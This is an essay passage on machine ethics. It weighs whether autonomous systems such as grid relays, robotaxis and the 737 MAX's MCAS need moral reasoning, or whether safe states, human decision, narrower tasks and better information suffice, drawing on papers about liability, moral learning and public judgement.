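Other philosophers care more about the difference between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reasons. According to *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Beavers proposed calling anything that does the right thing a moral agent, however its behaviour comes about, and distinguishing this from a *responsible* moral agent. By that definition, a frequency relay that saves the grid is a moral agent. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues from virtue ethics that right behaviour isn't enough, because a virtuous person acts for the right reasons and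 a program that infers patterns of behaviour lacks the experience needed to have such reasons.

If the machine behaves the same way under either view, people near it are equally safe. The difference matters when someone has to answer for the harm. Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical decision programs, want the blame to stay with the designers and builders. They say so in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight researchers reply separately to the same criticisms.

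Testing for "as if" behaviour is also difficult. Allen and colleagues describe a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. They note that matching people may be too low a standard, and for safety functions it clearly is. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to respond correctly to 1 alarm in 10, a failure rate at the bottom of the lowest safety integrity level.

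### Does the system need to meet surprises at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) point out in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that designers can often avoid unforeseen situations by narrowing the task. People have long dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers, or by limiting where the machines are used, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Even an unpredictable program can be harmless in a restricted setting. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but the worst a bad move could do was lose a board game.

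Narrowing a system's task makes it less useful. A robotaxi that drives only around a closed campus encounters few surprises, but it also serves few customers. A grid operator can't choose a more predictable environment, but designers can narrow what a system responds to, as they did with the frequency relay.

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes causal from moral complexity, which explains why some systems do not need to reason about harm themselves. An environment is causally complex when many factors can combine in an open-ended number of ways. It is also morally complex when those combinations create an open-ended range of morally different situations and nobody can write a fully specific rule for them. An automated factory may be causally complex, but if the only moral concern is to stop the machines when a person walks in, the designers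 can write that rule beforehand. Recognising the person may be very hard, but it is a factual problem. A care robot that must decide when a patient's health outweighs the patient's right to refuse medicine faces a moral problem.

Cave and colleagues think that uncertainty can also create moral complexity, because a system must then weigh the harm of missing a needed action against the harm of taking a needless one. The threshold rule does this with one preset ratio, so uncertainty alone doesn't seem to create that complexity. The difficulty starts when the two harms vary from case to case in ways that no available measurement tracks.

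### Could it stop, or ask someone?

The second step of the argument fails wherever a machine has a reliable safe state. An overpressure trip, for example, prevents an explosion without representing the explosion or the people nearby.

Where no such state exists, a person may be able to decide. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decision. A machine can therefore work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role, and they see no reason to think that machines will inevitably take on such a role.

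Two of the replies in Poulsen and colleagues address this question. Fabio Fossa argues that Corti is irrelevant to it because Corti isn't autonomous. He thinks the question arises only when a machine takes over an entire task that requires moral judgement from people, such as driving. He says designers could make the machine freeze whenever such judgement is needed, but it would then no longer be autonomous and few people would want it. Ben Byford adds that people are too slow to make many decisions, and that a machine with only safety features may do nothing in a situation it wasn't programmed for.

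Byford is right that some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them, as load shedding shows. Waymo's backlog in San Francisco suggests that even when decisions can wait a few seconds, there may be too many for people to handle. But these points establish only that a system must sometimes act without a person. A preset rule can do that, so the case for moral reasoning still depends on how morally complex the decisions are.

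### The wider case against moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the word "moral" because it invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. They would call a robot designed to prevent harm "safe" instead. They see a conflict between two common arguments for moral machines: that complex robots are unpredictable, and that moral reasoning would make the public trust them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

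In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser interlock keeps it from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a good machine would do. It also shows how a fixed rule can block a needed action, much as the aircraft's interlock did at Warsaw. Moral reasoning would help her only if the car could find out about the violence. An emergency override that recorded its use would let her leave without the car having to judge anything, although other drunk drivers could misuse it.

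In his reply, the roboticist Alan Winfield agrees that explicit ethical agents, in Moor's sense, are not inevitable, but he thought a moratorium premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed in 2019. The Andersons reply that ethics covers more than preventing harm, and that a robot might rightly push a child over to stop the child from running in front of a car. This is a good example of justified induced harm. But load shedding also harms some people to protect others, and people made that choice in advance rather than leaving it to the system.

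Adam Poulsen would combine the two approaches but always put safe design first. His example is a powered wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control before it hits anything. This is essentially a safety filter around an ethical decision about the user's independence. He would not let a surgical robot make ethical decisions, because one that interrupted the operation could injure the patient. Alejandro Rosas thinks that rules linking facts to actions are enough for today's robots, which work in limited domains. He thinks a care robot that has to make patients feel cared for might be an exception and need some moral reasoning of its own. He expects such reasoning to become unavoidable once machines can learn about every domain and move around freely.

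Formosa and Ryan conclude that there are strong reasons, all things considered, to develop moral machines responsibly, but their argument is about robots in rich social settings. A grid relay or a reactor trip would not need moral reasoning by Poulsen's and Rosas's standards either.

### What a manufacturer can prove

Moral reasoning would also change what a manufacturer has to prove. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) defines an implicit ethical agent as one that meets an expectation because it cannot violate it. An explicit ethical agent could violate the expectation and relies on its own judgement to meet it. A car that is an explicit ethical agent might break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident.

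They call a machine explicit only if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory, and nobody can guarantee that the machine will always follow that theory. A program that only picks the best number from a table of outcomes is implicit. ACAS X would therefore be implicit. The car that counts pedestrians, which Formosa and Ryan call explicit, would probably be implicit too.

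The two kinds of machine call for different evidence and different law:

| | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | Certain actions never happen | Certain considerations always enter the decision |
| What a harmful action indicates | A defect | Possibly poor judgement |
| Suitable legal rule | Product liability | Something close to a duty of care |

Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If its makers could work through every possible situation and show that it never pushes the child, it would be implicit, and they could offer a guarantee. In an ordinary home, they can show only that the robot generally avoids such actions, and if it did push a child, people would ask whether it had a good excuse.

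People injured by a system that reasons about harm could find it harder to hold its maker liable. When a relay trips wrongly because of a fault, the fault is evidence against its maker. The maker of an explicit agent, which does its own reasoning about harm, could argue that nothing was defective and the machine had made a reasonable decision. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warn that a gap in liability will open unless the law changes. Making manufacturers pay regardless of the cause would close the gap, but the researchers fear that this would discourage development and protect the technology from close examination.

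A safety integrity level would be hard to establish for an explicit agent. With ordinary safety equipment, engineers can define failure in advance and estimate how often it will happen. If the right action depends on the machine's own judgement in each case, they first have to agree on which of its actions were failures.

The formal version of the distinction is too strict. It requires every action an implicit agent rules out to count as a defect, and no acceptable action to count as one, so an implicit agent could never rule out an acceptable action. The warehouse truck's safety filter would fail this test whenever it slowed the truck more than necessary, even though it is designed so that the truck can't break its rule. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call the formal version preliminary, and their informal definition is more useful.

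### A smart grid that learns several values

Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis tests moral learning on a simulated smart grid, where users share energy. Its chapter *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain* explains the method, which has three parts:

- Learning agents observe the state of the grid, choose actions and adjust their behaviour to earn more reward.
- Judging agents each represent one moral value. They apply written moral rules to every action and turn the result into a reward.
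- A further process looks for dilemmas, in which no action satisfies all the values. It asks the human user what to do, learns the user's preferences for each kind of situation, and asks less often as it learns.

The third part requires the learning agent to receive a separate reward for each value. Suppose one action scores 0.9 for the household's comfort and 0.1 for fairness to its neighbours, and another scores 0.5 for both. Both actions average 0.5, so an agent that received only the average could not detect the conflict between comfort and fairness in the first.

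Chaput deliberately avoided trolley problems. His simulation includes everyday moments when energy is plentiful and the right choice, such as taking only what one needs, is easy. He evaluates each part separately before building the next, so he can test the learning algorithms on ordinary mathematical rewards before the judging agents supply moral ones.

A high reward shows that the agents learned what the judges score, but not that the scores are right. Chaput made the design choices without consulting users, and says a real deployment should involve them. His agents do something like what Allen and colleagues asked for, because they apply moral values in situations nobody had listed individually. But people still wrote the rules and settled the dilemmas. There is also time to ask a user when sharing energy, but not in an emergency.

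Asking users doesn't remove the designer's moral choices either. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's preferences only moves those choices elsewhere, where they may be harder to notice. Someone must still decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Suppose a plan for sharing electricity would benefit three households by 1 unit each and harm two others by 3 units each. A majority vote would approve the plan by three to two, but adding up the benefits and harms would reject it, because the total is 3 − 6 = −3.

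### Judging the machine or its designers

All of this assumes that people can judge a machine's conduct apart from the choices of those who designed it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested that assumption on 1,002 American adults. Each read about a runaway mine train with four people aboard, who would die unless someone diverted it towards a single miner. The researchers randomly varied whom the participants had to judge:

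| Subject of the judgement | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly. Mentioning the engineers cut approval of the robot's action by about 10 percentage points, although the action was the same, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that people judge the engineers more strictly than the repairman is weaker, because both comparisons were at or near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

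Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. The first is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and the second is that some people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. The first would apply to every trip setting and cost function, because each is a standing policy. But the study used one stylised dilemma, and a survey can't determine which of these judgements is correct. A majority in every group also favoured diverting the train. If the result holds for real systems, a company that gives its machine moral reasoning should not expect the public to stop judging the engineers.

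### Would moral reasoning have prevented these failures?

In the 2019 British power cut, many small generators disconnected because their protection mistook a national shortage for a local island, a section of the network cut off from the main grid but still powered by local generators. A controller that reasoned about harm might have recognised that leaving a weakened grid could black out many people, and waited for stronger evidence. But this comparison is much the same each time, so engineers could make it once for all the generators, as they did when they relaxed the protection setting. They could also narrow the protection's task, since an island can survive only where local generation roughly matches demand, and some generators may therefore not need such sensitive protection. The strongest case is for a reliable signal showing whether a generator is still connected to the main grid,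 which would prevent needless disconnections without missing more islands, although it would cost money to install at thousands of sites.

MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software, pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought it. The best argument for moral reasoning here is that a system that reasoned about harm would have treated their resistance as evidence of its own mistake. However, if it relied on the false sensor reading, it would have concluded that the aircraft was about to stall and that pushing the nose down would save everyone aboard. Boeing's redesign used the other two remedies. It gave MCAS better information by comparing the two sensors, and it narrowed the system's task by limiting its activations and authority. Narrowing the task seems best because it doesn't depend on either sensor being right.

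The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman while pulling over is the strongest example in favour of moral reasoning, because concern about having hurt someone is a reason to check before moving. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should have stayed still unless the chance of someone being underneath was below about 1 in 10,000. A system that considered how bad it would be to have misclassified the collision would probably have waited. But it would have been applying the threshold rule, which designers could build in as a cost function. Narrowing the car's task so that it never moved after hitting something until a person had checked would also have worked, but would have blocked more streets. Better detection would have prevented most of those extra blockages.

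Better information looks like the best remedy in hindsight, because investigators can name the measurement that would have helped. Supporters of moral reasoning in machines can fairly reply that they are concerned with accidents nobody has investigated yet. In two of these cases, the machine even had the evidence it needed, from a second sensor on the 737 MAX and from a taxi camera that had captured the woman's legs. A system that searched all available data for signs that it was hurting someone might have used that evidence even if nobody had foreseen the accident. But it would mainly have needed skill in interpreting the evidence, because once the taxi's software had recognised a person under the car, it would have faced no difficult moral question.
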